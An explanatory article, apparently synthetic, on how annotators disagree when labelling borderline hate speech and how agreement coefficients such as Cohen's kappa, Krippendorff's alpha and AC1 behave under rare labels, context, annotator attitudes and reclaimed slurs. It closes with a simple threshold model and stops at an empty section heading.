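# Annotator disagreement on borderline hate speech and its effects on training and evaluating classifiers

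## Hate-speech labels and how agreement on them is measured

Hate speech is speech that attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a nationality. Laws, platforms and researchers define its boundaries differently. Large platforms receive far more posts each day than any staff could read, so they use classifiers to look for hate speech. A classifier is a program that gives each post a label, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", or a score that moderators can use to rank posts for review.

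Most programs that detect hate speech learn from examples. To build a dataset, people called annotators read several thousand posts and label each one. Training then adjusts the program until its output closely matches their labels. Researchers also use annotators' labels to test the finished program on posts it wasn't trained on. A large language model may need only a written definition in its instructions instead of this training, but researchers still need human labels to measure how often it is right.

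Annotators often give different labels to the same post. Many posts are borderline, meaning they fall close to the line between hate speech and everything else under a given definition. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "the refugees will live off our money", which is plainly a generalisation and perhaps unfair, but not plainly hate speech. A post is unanimous if all the annotators who saw it gave it the same label, and contested otherwise. Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators give the same labels to the same posts, and researchers usually report it as a single number between 0 and 1. That number is easy to misread, especially for hate speech, because hate speech is rare.

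### From a sample of posts to a tested classifier

Researchers building a dataset first define hate speech and write guidelines, which give annotators the definition, rules and examples. They then collect posts, but a random sample contains very little hate speech. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, on average across eight languages, so 10,000 random tweets would contain about 29 hateful ones. Most researchers therefore look for posts that are more likely to be hateful by searching for slurs, hashtags or known offenders. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, point out that the resulting data can be quite unlike the posts a classifier processes once a platform uses it. The share of hateful posts in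 a dataset thus depends largely on how the researchers searched.

Next, several annotators label each post independently. Three is a common number because an odd number avoids ties when there are only two labels. The researchers compute agreement on these original labels, then aggregate them into one label per post, usually by keeping the majority label, the one that most of the post's annotators chose. The dataset then typically holds only that label, so a post that two of three annotators called hateful looks the same as one that all three called hateful.

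The researchers then use most of the posts for training and hold back the rest as a test set. They score the classifier by comparing its predictions on the test posts with those posts' majority labels.

Accuracy, the simplest score, is the share of test posts on which the prediction matches the label. It is a weak measure when one class is rare. If 50 of 1,000 test posts are labeled "hateful", a program that predicts "not hateful" for every post is 95% accurate.

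Macro-F1 guards against this by scoring each class separately. For the hateful class, precision is the share of the posts flagged by the classifier that really carry the label "hateful", and recall is the share of all posts with that label that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation gives an F1 for the other class, and macro-F1 is the average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose a classifier flags 60 of the 1,000 posts and is right about 30 of them. On hateful posts, its precision is 0.50, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is about 0.55. Its F1 on the other class is about 0.97, so its macro-F1 is 0.76. The program that never flags anything has the same accuracy, 95%, but a macro-F1 of 0.49.

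Both scores are calculated as if the test label were correct. If different annotators could easily have given a contested post the opposite label, a classifier's "mistake" on that post may mean very little. This is the practical reason to measure agreement before trusting a score.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement (Aₒ, for "observed") is the number of posts on which two annotators gave the same label, divided by the total number of posts. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across datasets. Artstein and Poesio's standard survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, gives two reasons. Two people who label at random will agree on half the posts if there are two equally likely labels, but only on a third if there are three. And if one label is much more common than the other, two people who both use it most of the time will agree most of the time,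 even if they choose labels without reading the posts.

The remedy is to estimate how much agreement chance alone would produce, Aₑ for "expected", and to report how much of the remaining room the annotators filled:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance (Aₑ), and negative for less agreement than that. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate Aₑ.

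**Cohen's kappa** is for two annotators who both label every post. It takes each annotator's own habits as given. If annotator A calls a share a of the posts hateful and annotator B a share b, then

Aₑ = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

With more than two labels there is one such product for each label, and Aₑ is their sum.

**Fleiss's kappa** is for three or more annotators, with the same number of labels on every post. For a post with c labels, of which n₁ fall in class 1, n₂ in class 2 and so on, agreement is the share of pairs of labels that match:

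agreement on the post = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [c(c − 1)]

If two annotators say "hateful" and a third says "not hateful", one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so the post scores 0.33. Aₒ is the average of these scores over all posts. To calculate Aₑ, Fleiss pooled all the annotators' labels. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of all labels in each class, then Aₑ = p₁² + p₂² + …. The formula for κ is the same as before.

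The name "Fleiss's kappa" has caused a good deal of confusion. The coefficient extends Scott's pi, an older measure that also pools the annotators' labels, and is not really an extension of Cohen's kappa. The difference shows when two annotators have different thresholds, meaning that they start to call a post hate speech at different levels of severity. Suppose A flags 20 posts out of 100, and B flags the same 20 and 30 more. They agree on 70. Cohen's kappa is 0.40, since part of the gap between their flagging rates goes into its estimate of chance agreement. Pooling their labels gives 0.34.

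Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, criticize Cohen's kappa because systematic disagreement can raise it, even though such disagreement is evidence of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio accept both versions of the measure. On their reading, Cohen's version estimates chance agreement for the two particular annotators, the pooled version estimates it for any two annotators, and researchers should choose according to which they are interested in. For a hate-speech dataset, that is usually the pooled version, because researchers want to know whether two other people would have produced the same data.

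**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement among labels on the same post, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if labels were unrelated to posts. For plain categories, Dₒ is the share of label pairs that differ, and Dₑ is 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …), multiplied by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. Each p is the share of labels in one category, and n is the number of labels that share a post with at least one other label. In an example from Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, two observers each make ten yes-or-no judgements and agree on six. Of the 20 judgements, 14 are "no" and 6 are "yes", so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4)/(14 × 6), or 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

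Alpha works with any number of annotators and allows for missing labels, which is convenient when many people each label a few posts. It also handles severity scales, which record how hateful a post is instead of whether it is hateful. On such a scale, a 4 against a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, so alpha weights each pair of ratings by the distance between them. With two annotators, unordered categories and many posts, alpha is practically the same as Scott's pi. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to choosing a coefficient, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in this situation, but that is true only if the two annotators use each label the same number of times.

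Krippendorff's customary minimum for agreement is 0.80, or about 0.67 where some uncertainty does no harm and the conclusions are tentative. Another widely used convention labels kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". A paper may therefore report "moderate" agreement on data that Krippendorff would advise against using at all. James notes that researchers do not all accept these conventional cut-offs, but the reasoning behind the strict ones is sound enough. Hayes and Krippendorff observe that investigators like to show that agreement is significantly better than chance, which is close to irrelevant. Data that are only a little better than chance are still bad, and users need to know how far agreement falls short of 1.

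### Why rare labels pull the coefficients down

Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, pointed out that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category dominates. If 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other, two annotators assigning labels at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of them. An observed agreement of 90% is then slightly worse than chance.

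In a hate-speech example of the same effect, two annotators label 100 posts and both flag the same number of posts.

| | Both say hateful | Only one says hateful | Neither says hateful | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each flags 50 posts | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Each flags 5 posts | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| Each flags 5 posts | 3 | 4 | 93 | 96% | 90.5% | 0.58 |

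The counts make the drop in kappa from 0.80 to −0.05 look reasonable, though some writers treat it as a paradox. In the middle row, each annotator found five hateful posts, with none in common, so they were not picking out the same thing. Their 90% agreement consists entirely of posts that neither of them flagged. In the last row, they share three of the five hateful posts that each found, and a kappa of 0.58 describes that fairly.

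A recent study produced figures very close to those in the last row. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) used image generators to produce hateful pictures in which cats, pigs and other characters stand in for human groups, then asked trained annotators whether each of 13,124 pictures was hateful. The first two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the pictures, but alpha was only 0.562. Harmless pictures were the rare class here, since 95.9% of the pictures ended up labeled "hateful", but the arithmetic is the same whichever class is rare. The published counts imply that when one of the two annotators called a picture harmless, the other agreed only 58% of the time, compared with 98% when one called it hateful.

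Percentage agreement and alpha rank the tasks in opposite order. Chu and colleagues report that annotators agreed on 98.2% of pictures made from a text description and 92.6% of those made by editing an existing image or through a conversation. They give no separate alphas, but their counts yield about 0.06 for the text-based pictures and about 0.61 for the others. Among the 7,956 text-based pictures, the annotators split on 141 and both called just five harmless. With so few harmless pictures, the data offer hardly any evidence on whether the annotators could tell harmless from harmful ones. The alpha near zero reflects that lack of evidence and does not show that the annotators were careless. Tonneau and colleagues found the same pattern with scams, on which annotators agreed more than 97% of the time with an average kappa of 0.25 across languages.

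The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, to avoid such results. His idea was that annotators guess only on the items they find hard, so that ordinary coefficients overstate how much agreement is due to luck. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but for two classes its expected agreement is

Aₑ = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of all labels that say "hateful". At p = 0.5 this is 0.5, as for kappa. As hateful posts become rarer it falls towards zero, while kappa's estimate rises towards one. On the three rows of the table AC1 comes to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.96. James describes it as more stable under imbalance, and it certainly is.

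AC1 is stable, but it fails Hayes and Krippendorff's requirement that a reliability coefficient be zero when labels have no statistical relationship to the things they describe. If two annotators each independently flag 5% of posts at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of posts, and kappa will be about 0 but AC1 about 0.90. The middle row of the table is a worse case, with an AC1 of 0.89 for two annotators who never agreed that a post was hateful. In AC1's defence, real annotators do not label at random, and recognising a harmless post takes judgement that kappa treats as chance, but hate-speech datasets are rarely built to measure that ability. For these datasets, kappa or alpha seems the better headline figure, reported with raw agreement (as Chu and colleagues do) and, ideally, agreement on the rare class alone.

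### Agreement values from hate-speech datasets

The values below come from studies of German tweets about the mid-2010s refugee crisis, tweets in eight languages and from four English-speaking countries, and the generated pictures.

| Source | Material | Classes | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, 2017 | German tweets | 2 | Six researchers, two per tweet | Alpha 0.38 |
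| Ross and colleagues, 2017 | German tweets | 2, or a six-point scale | 56 internet users | Alpha 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Tonneau and colleagues, 2026 | Tweets in general | 3: hate, offensive, neutral | Trained native speakers, three per tweet | Fleiss's kappa 0.50 |
| Tonneau and colleagues, 2026 | Hateful tweets only | 2: violent, non-violent | Two per tweet | Cohen's kappa 0.65 |
| Chu and colleagues, 2026 | Generated pictures | 2 | Trained, first two per picture | Alpha 0.562 |

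None of these reaches 0.67. The numbers in the table do not support ranking the newer datasets above the older one.

Prevalence is the most obvious obstacle to comparing agreement coefficients. Internet users in the German survey called between a third and two fifths of the tweets hateful, compared with well under 1% of ordinary tweets and nearly all of the pictures. Equally careful annotators would produce different coefficients in the three cases.

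The set of classes matters as much. Suppose two annotators sort 100 posts into hate, offensive (rude or insulting without counting as hate speech) and neutral. They agree on 60 neutral posts, 10 offensive and 10 hateful. On the other 20, one chooses offensive and the other hate, with each annotator choosing hate for ten. Kappa is 0.64. With the same judgements, merging hate and offensive into one class raises it to 1.00, while merging offensive and neutral, so that the only question is whether a post is hate speech, lowers it to 0.38. This also affects the interpretation of the 0.50 for tweets. Merely offensive tweets far outnumber hateful ones, so a three-class kappa on ordinary tweets probably reflects mainly how well people separate offensive from neutral. It may be a poor measure of agreement on the boundary of hate speech.

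For graded labels, measured agreement also depends on whether the labels are treated as ordered. Hayes and Krippendorff computed alpha for five observers who rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when the ratings were treated as an ordered scale but 0.48 when they were treated as four unrelated categories, because most disagreements were between neighbouring points.

The choice of material can also affect agreement. Chu and colleagues started with 792 images from a message board. They modeled some of their pictures on the 35 that two reviewers both judged hateful by all their criteria, and made the rest from 30 further images that both reviewers had also found hateful. Such screening removes many hard cases before annotation starts, so agreement should be higher than on unscreened posts. The annotators in the table also differ, as some had training and others were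 volunteers filling in a survey.

Finally, a coefficient is an estimate, and papers often leave out its margin of error. In the newspaper example, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81, which includes Krippendorff's 0.80. The German survey used only 20 tweets, and a different 20 might have given noticeably different figures. Comparisons are safest within one study, where the definition, classes and coefficient stay the same and only one thing changes.

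### Reliability and validity

Agreement coefficients measure reliability, which is whether other annotators with the same guidelines would give the same label. None of them measures validity, which is whether the label captures what the researchers meant by hate speech. Fortuna and colleagues illustrate the difference with three annotators who all agree that cats are better than dogs. Their agreement is perfect, but it shows only that all three prefer cats.

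Reliability is easy to raise at the expense of validity. Guidelines could tell annotators to mark a post as hateful if and only if it contains a word from a list of slurs. Agreement would be nearly perfect because the task would require no judgement. But annotators would wrongly mark posts as hateful when members of a group use an old slur among themselves, and they would miss posts that call for the expulsion of a minority in polite language. A classifier trained and tested on such data could still score very well on accuracy and macro-F1, since its test labels would contain the same errors as its training labels. Haste may have a similar effect. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and can inflate agreement for the wrong reasons.

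The pictures in Chu and colleagues' study show a subtler version of the problem. Before labelling, annotators saw the human version of each scene, or a description of it, so they knew which stereotype to look for. The guidelines still required a recognisable cue in the generated picture itself, and the procedure is defensible for auditing image generators. But the labels record what an informed viewer sees. As Chu and colleagues acknowledge when describing their protocol, the 96% figure doesn't show whether someone scrolling past the same cat would recognise an insult to a human group.

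It is less clear whether low agreement makes labels invalid. Artstein and Poesio set out the traditional view that labels must be reliable to be valid. On this view, if annotators contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. That is hard to dispute for part-of-speech tags or medical codes, but for hate speech it assumes that every post has one correct label that careful people would find. Fortuna and colleagues reject that assumption. If some readers see a post as an attack and others see it as a clumsy joke, a split among the annotators may be accurate, and guidelines that forced them to agree would lose information. Researchers cannot distinguish this kind of split from inattention by kappa alone, because both lower it in the same way.

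## Why annotators disagree about hate speech

Kappa and alpha measure how much annotators disagree, but not why. The four main explanations are carelessness, missing context, unclear rules and real differences in judgement. A researcher can drop careless annotators, supply the missing context or rewrite an unclear rule, but if people simply judge a post differently, there may be nothing to fix.

### Four explanations for one split vote

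In *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022) gave two annotators the YouTube comment "Take your country back my fellow citizens!" without any context. One labelled it "violent", meaning that it incites physical violence against a person or group, and the other labelled it "acceptable". Any of the four explanations would fit this disagreement.

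Annotators may disagree because some of them click through comments without reading carefully. Careless annotators get easy posts wrong as well as hard ones, so researchers look for disagreement on posts that should be obvious. They also include attention checks, which are questions that anyone who is reading will get right, and show people a post a second time to see whether they repeat their label. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, removed annotator accounts with conflicting personal details, because an account that changes all its details almost certainly belongs to a spammer.

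Another possibility is that both annotators read carefully but imagined different settings. One may have pictured an election rally and the other an argument about immigrants. Researchers can test this by showing annotators the surrounding discussion and checking whether they agree. This comment came from an aggressive thread under a video about pandemic job losses on a right-wing populist channel, and both annotators who saw it in that thread labelled it "violent".

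Unclear rules could also have produced the split. If "violent" means inciting physical violence, annotators still have to decide whether a hint is enough, and two people may decide differently without noticing. Such disagreement tends to concentrate on one kind of post, and annotators who explain their labels will give different readings of the same rule. If the split disappears when the researchers add a sentence about hints, the unclear rule caused it. Outsiders can seldom check this because earlier studies were fairly vague about the guidelines their annotators received, as *Annotating for Hate Speech* (Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues, 2020) pointed out.

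Finally, two people can agree about the setting and the rule but disagree about whether this sentence breaks it. One reads it as a threat to people whom the speaker doesn't regard as citizens, and the other reads it as ordinary politics about jobs. A real difference in judgement should remain after researchers have dealt with the other three causes. The same person should also judge similar posts the same way, and those judgements will often correlate with something else about the person, such as political views. Consistency alone is weak evidence of a real difference in judgement, because an annotator who clicks "acceptable" every time is also consistent.

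### The same comments with and without context

The experiment by Ljubešić and colleagues is a good test of the effect of missing context because they changed little else. They took 10,759 comments and replies from 100 discussion threads under YouTube videos about COVID-19. Their ten annotators were master's students in Ljubljana who had each labelled about 50,000 comments in earlier projects. In the first round, two annotators labelled each comment while reading the whole thread. Two weeks later, two other annotators from the same ten labelled it without the thread.

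The labels were acceptable, inappropriate (obscene or vulgar), offensive and violent. "Offensive" included contempt and dehumanisation, which many other schemes count as hate speech. Ljubešić and colleagues treated the four labels as an ordered scale and calculated alpha for each annotator against the others. The table gives the median of the ten values, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| | With context | Without context |
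|---|---|---|
| All | 0.617 (0.507–0.708) | 0.582 (0.407–0.633) |
| Top-level comments | 0.617 (0.507–0.705) | 0.607 (0.390–0.645) |
| Replies | 0.600 (0.464–0.711) | 0.548 (0.434–0.620) |

Context raised agreement for eight of the ten annotators. The improvement was statistically significant overall and for replies (p = 0.014 for both), but not for top-level comments (p = 0.084). This difference is plausible because a reply usually depends more on what came before it.

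The effect is small, though. Alpha rose from 0.582 to 0.617, which means that disagreement relative to chance fell by roughly 8%. It fell by about 12% for replies and by less than 3% for top-level comments. Even when these very experienced annotators could see the whole thread, their agreement stayed below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.67.

Annotators also judged comments somewhat more harshly in context, calling 71.6% acceptable, compared with 74.1% in isolation. The shift was most striking for violent comments. Ljubešić and colleagues found 62 pairs of labels that changed from "violent" in context to "acceptable" in isolation, and only 23 that changed the other way. Both annotators who saw "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" in isolation labeled it acceptable, while both who knew that the video showed the US president meeting members of Congress labeled it violent. Checking whether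 the two annotators in isolation agreed would not have revealed that they lacked relevant context.

The 8% may overstate or understate how much context helps. A hostile thread may push both annotators towards a harsh label whether or not the comment deserves it, which would raise agreement without improving the labels. But a thread may not show who is speaking or what the speaker's friends would take the words to mean, so fuller context might have helped more.

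### Attitudes, identity and dialect

The Ljubljana students were all in their twenties, grew up in the same small country and took similar degrees. Ljubešić and colleagues chose such a uniform group to keep social differences out of the experiment. Other researchers have recruited varied annotators to see how much their labels differ.

In *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, But More by Individual*, Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) asked online workers from 50 countries to score the same social media comments for toxicity, which is broader than hate speech and includes rude and abusive language generally. The 18,125 ratings differed significantly between countries, but more between individuals. Some of the individual variation may be carelessness, a common concern with paid online work.

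In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied what explains such differences in the United States. They had 641 people rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, and used three attention checks to catch careless participants. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained harmless swearing, and five were harmless and written in African American English, a dialect that classifiers often wrongly flag as toxic. The participants then answered questions about their beliefs.

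Annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings of the anti-Black posts better than their identity did. Their average racism ratings for these posts correlated at −0.57 with their scores on a scale of racist beliefs, −0.44 with political conservatism, and +0.53 with the belief that hate speech does harm. Women gave somewhat higher ratings than men. Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

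Annotators who were more conservative rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive, but the posts in African American English and the swearing as more offensive. An annotator's threshold for offensiveness can therefore vary with the type of post.

The size of these correlations is hard to interpret because the racist-beliefs scale measures, among other things, denial that racial inequality exists, and some of the posts expressed much the same view ("Where is white history month?"). Part of the correlation may only mean that people aren't offended by opinions they share. Sap and colleagues also asked for personal reactions and deliberately gave no definition, which leaves more room for attitudes to affect the ratings. In a second study, set up like an ordinary dataset, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. The association with racist beliefs remained but looked much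 weaker.

In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) asked 170 people to judge one hateful and one neutral post against 39 statements such as "This post encourages violence". They reduced these to 13 statements on five dimensions and found that one statistical model did not fit different groups of people equally well. They concluded that age and personality substantially influence how people label hate speech.

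Sang and Stanton's result for age supports only a limited conclusion. The two age groups differed in how widely their answers scattered around the model's predictions, but not significantly in how their answers to the statements were related or in their baseline answers. This doesn't mean that older people find posts more or less hateful. The study also used only two posts, and 143 of its 170 participants were between 18 and 33.

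### How much of the disagreement demographics explain

A real difference between groups of annotators can still explain little of the variation in their ratings. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated how much of this variation comes from differences between posts and how much from annotators' recorded traits. The table shows four of the datasets they used: one from Sap and colleagues' work; POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments that people in the United States rated for offensiveness; a large toxicity dataset that Kumar and colleagues published in 2021; and a set of toxicity ratings from volunteers in 87 countries.

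| Dataset | Traits recorded | Due to the post | Due to traits | Due to neither | Traits' share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Demographics, attitudes | 57% | 4.5% | 39% | 10% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 24% | 10.6% | 65% | 14% |
| POPQUORN | Demographics | 29% | 2.9% | 68% | 4% |
| Volunteers in 87 countries | Demographics | 42% | 1.7% | 57% | 3% |

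Disagreement means that people rate the same post differently, so the last column leaves out the differences between posts. It divides the variation due to annotators' traits by all the variation that remains. In the two datasets with only demographics, such as age and gender, these traits account for 3% to 4% of the disagreement. Adding attitudes and habits seems to raise this to 10% to 14%, although those figures come from different datasets. By comparison, Hu and Collier found that similar information explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

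The remaining 86% to 97% is individual only in the sense that no recorded trait predicts it. It includes lasting differences between people, but also inattention, different guesses about context and different readings of the instructions. The regression also assumes that a trait shifts ratings in the same direction on every post. Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts and higher ratings to posts in African American English. These effects partly cancel out in a dataset with both kinds of post, so the figures are best read as low estimates of how much traits matter.

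Some of the demographic effects in earlier work haven't held up. Maurer and colleagues re-examined POPQUORN, where the original analysis had found significant differences by age, race and other traits. That analysis accounted for differences between posts but not for each annotator having rated many posts. The 13,036 ratings Maurer and colleagues used came from only 262 people, so a few harsh raters in one age group could make the whole group look harsh. Every significant effect disappeared when they allowed each annotator a personal baseline. In hate-speech ratings from another 1,385 annotators, they again found that no demographic trait mattered by itself once they had modelled individuals.

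The groups in POPQUORN may differ in ways that 262 people are too few to confirm. The estimates hardly changed between the two analyses. People aged 25 to 29, for example, rated posts about 0.30 points lower than the comparison group in both, but the margin of error was more than three times larger in the second.

Other studies do find group differences. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a strong demographic signal in the Kumar data, especially for age, but a weak one in a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers. Maurer and colleagues analysed three parts of the Kumar data. Only two annotator characteristics mattered in all three, and both are close to the rating itself: whether people were fine with seeing the particular post and whether they wanted it removed.

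Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied polarisation, where ratings cluster around two or more separate points instead of one. Across four datasets, they found that dividing annotators by gender or race consistently left each group less polarised than dividing them at random. This is compatible with the results of Maurer and colleagues, who tested for average differences across all posts. Women may rate one post higher than men and another lower, with no difference on average. Maurer and colleagues found signs of this in a dataset where women tended to give higher ratings to posts containing slurs about prostitution.

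Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also report that on some comments no possible grouping of the annotators removes the polarisation. This happened only in the two datasets with five or six ratings per comment, probably because there were so few ratings. With more than ten ratings on a five-point scale, at least three annotators must have given the same rating, and those three form a group without polarisation. With five ratings there may be no such group. The finding is a reason to collect more ratings per post, but it isn't evidence that some disagreement is unrelated to who the annotators are.

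Demographics do not seem to explain most of the disagreement. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, added demographic information to models that predict individual annotators' toxicity labels and found no significant improvement. Their title refers to the error of reasoning from a group's average to its members. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, found that demographics guessed from people's survey answers were about as useful for prediction as their true demographics, which suggests that the survey answers already contained most of the useful information.

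### Reclaimed slurs and annotators from the targeted community

One response to disagreement is to recruit annotators from the group that the speech targets. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to content about Asian people. Recruiting from the targeted group therefore raises or lowers the ratings depending on the group, but it may not make annotators agree more.

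Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this on reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves to show solidarity or pride. They collected 100 posts for each of three slurs, the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word, and recruited 21 annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. Annotators labelled only posts containing a slur that a community they belonged to has reclaimed. They said whether the use was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

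| Alpha | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is not in the group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

These values are very low. The rarity of one label can't explain all of them, since annotators called the use derogatory 58.5% of the time. It may explain the −0.06, if nearly everyone would report an outsider who uses the n-word.

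So members of the targeted community still disagree with one another. Chance and colleagues go further and describe the disagreement as a substantive signal of how communities negotiate meaning, not as noise or error. Some of their interviews support this. One trans participant did not reclaim the f-word, regarding it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. Someone else in the same broad community could reasonably feel otherwise, and more information about a post would not resolve their disagreement.

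But the study can't show how much of the disagreement is of this kind. The annotators received no training and saw each post without its thread or author. Some disagreement came from missing context. Two annotators chose opposite labels for one tweet because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Unclear rules also left annotators unsure how to label posts that used the f-word for cigarettes or the b-word for a dog. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so community members may still agree with each other more than other people would. With 21 annotators, mostly recruited through networks for AI researchers, the exact values could easily have been different.

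### Whether a contested post has one correct label

According to Kralj Novak et al. (2022), most annotation projects assume that each item has a single preferred or even correct annotation. The case against that assumption for hate speech runs roughly as follows:

1. Careful annotators who see the same post, in context and under the same rules, still give it different labels.
2. They differ because of their values and experience, and none of them has made a mistake.
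3. If the post had one correct label, anyone who gave it another label would have made a mistake.
4. So the post has no single correct label.

There is good evidence that careful people still disagree. The students in Ljubljana had years of practice between them and could read the whole thread. Sang and Stanton cite a study in which two professional moderators reached a kappa of only 0.46. They also argue that agreement will be strong only if annotators are very alike, but even that may be optimistic, since the Ljubljana students were very alike and had a median alpha of 0.617. It is probably true that no experiment has supplied the full context and perfectly clear rules, and that agreement would be higher if one did, but it's hard to believe that it would be complete.

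The claim that nobody has made a mistake is much harder to establish. Disagreement alone doesn't show it, because careful people also disagree about questions that plainly have an answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Showing that labels follow from attitudes doesn't establish it either. Racist beliefs may explain why some of Sap and colleagues' participants saw little wrong with the anti-Black posts, but their judgements could still be mistaken.

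Whether disagreement means that some annotators are wrong depends on what they were asked to decide. If the task is to say how offensive they personally find a post, two honest people can give different answers and both be right. But a platform or a court usually wants to know whether a post breaks a rule, and a stated policy can make one answer correct. Suppose a policy defines hate speech to include any call, even an implied one, to drive people out of a country because of their origin, and requires annotators to judge posts by the surrounding thread. Someone who thinks this policy is too strict can still apply it. If the thread makes it plain that "take your country back" means expelling immigrants, then "not hate speech" is the wrong label under the policy, even if most of the annotators chose it.

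This reply works only within limits. A policy needs words like "implied", and people will disagree about what those mean. Ross and colleagues found that agreement stayed very low among annotators who had read Twitter's definition. The policy may also leave some posts undecided, and the argument then applies to them again. Having a policy also doesn't establish that its definition is right, so two platforms may label the same post differently and each be correct by its own rules.

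Annotators may also disagree because they lack the information needed to determine the correct label. If a policy permits a reclaimed slur only when the author belongs to the group it targets, each post in Chance and colleagues' study has a correct answer on that point, but the answer depends on who wrote the post, which the annotators could not see. Their split votes would then reflect missing information, which adding more annotators would not supply.

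## Why agreement is lowest on moderately hateful content

Whether annotators agree about a post depends heavily on how hateful it is. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes* (2019) reports an analysis of 5,665 crowd ratings of 1,133 social media comments, five per comment. Agreement was lowest on moderately hateful comments and higher at both extremes of the hatefulness scale. Extreme comments therefore probably need fewer ratings to reach a stable result.

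Agreement could be lowest on moderately hateful comments because they are harder to understand, but the same pattern would appear if annotators understood them equally well and had different thresholds for hate speech. The rating scale may also account for some of the drop, because it leaves less room for disagreement near its ends.

### A model of different thresholds

Suppose that all annotators perceive the same severity in a post, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each annotator has a fixed threshold and calls a post hateful if its severity is above that threshold. If thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, about two thirds of annotators have a threshold between 3.5 and 6.5. The probability that a randomly chosen annotator calls a post of severity s hateful is the share of thresholds below s:

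p = Φ((s − 5) / 1.5)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two annotators agree if both call the post hateful or neither does, so

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Severity of the post | Probability that an annotator says "hateful" | Probability that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.996 | 0.99 |

Annotators agree almost perfectly on posts of severity 1 because hardly anyone's threshold is that low, and on posts of severity 9 because hardly anyone's is that high. At severity 5, half of the annotators have thresholds below the post's severity and half have thresholds above it, so two annotators agree only half the time. In this model, all annotators are careful and understand a post of severity 5 as easily as a post of severity 1, so they disagree only because their thresholds differ.

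Agreement is lowest for posts at the average threshold, which is not necessarily the middle of the severity scale, so a moderately hateful post is not always a borderline one. If a narrower definition of hate speech moved the average threshold to 7, two annotators would agree on a post of severity 5 about 83% of the time.

Making annotators more alike narrows the range of severity over which agreement dips, but doesn't raise its lowest point. Halving the standard deviation among annotators raises agreement at severity 6 from 0.62 to 0.83 but leaves it at 0.50 at severity 5. Overall agreement improves because fewer posts are close enough to the boundary to cause disputes.

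In this model, an annotator with a lower threshold flags every post that an annotator with a higher threshold flags. Real annotators are less consistent, so a more realistic model has to allow for exceptions.

### Estimating thresholds from real labels

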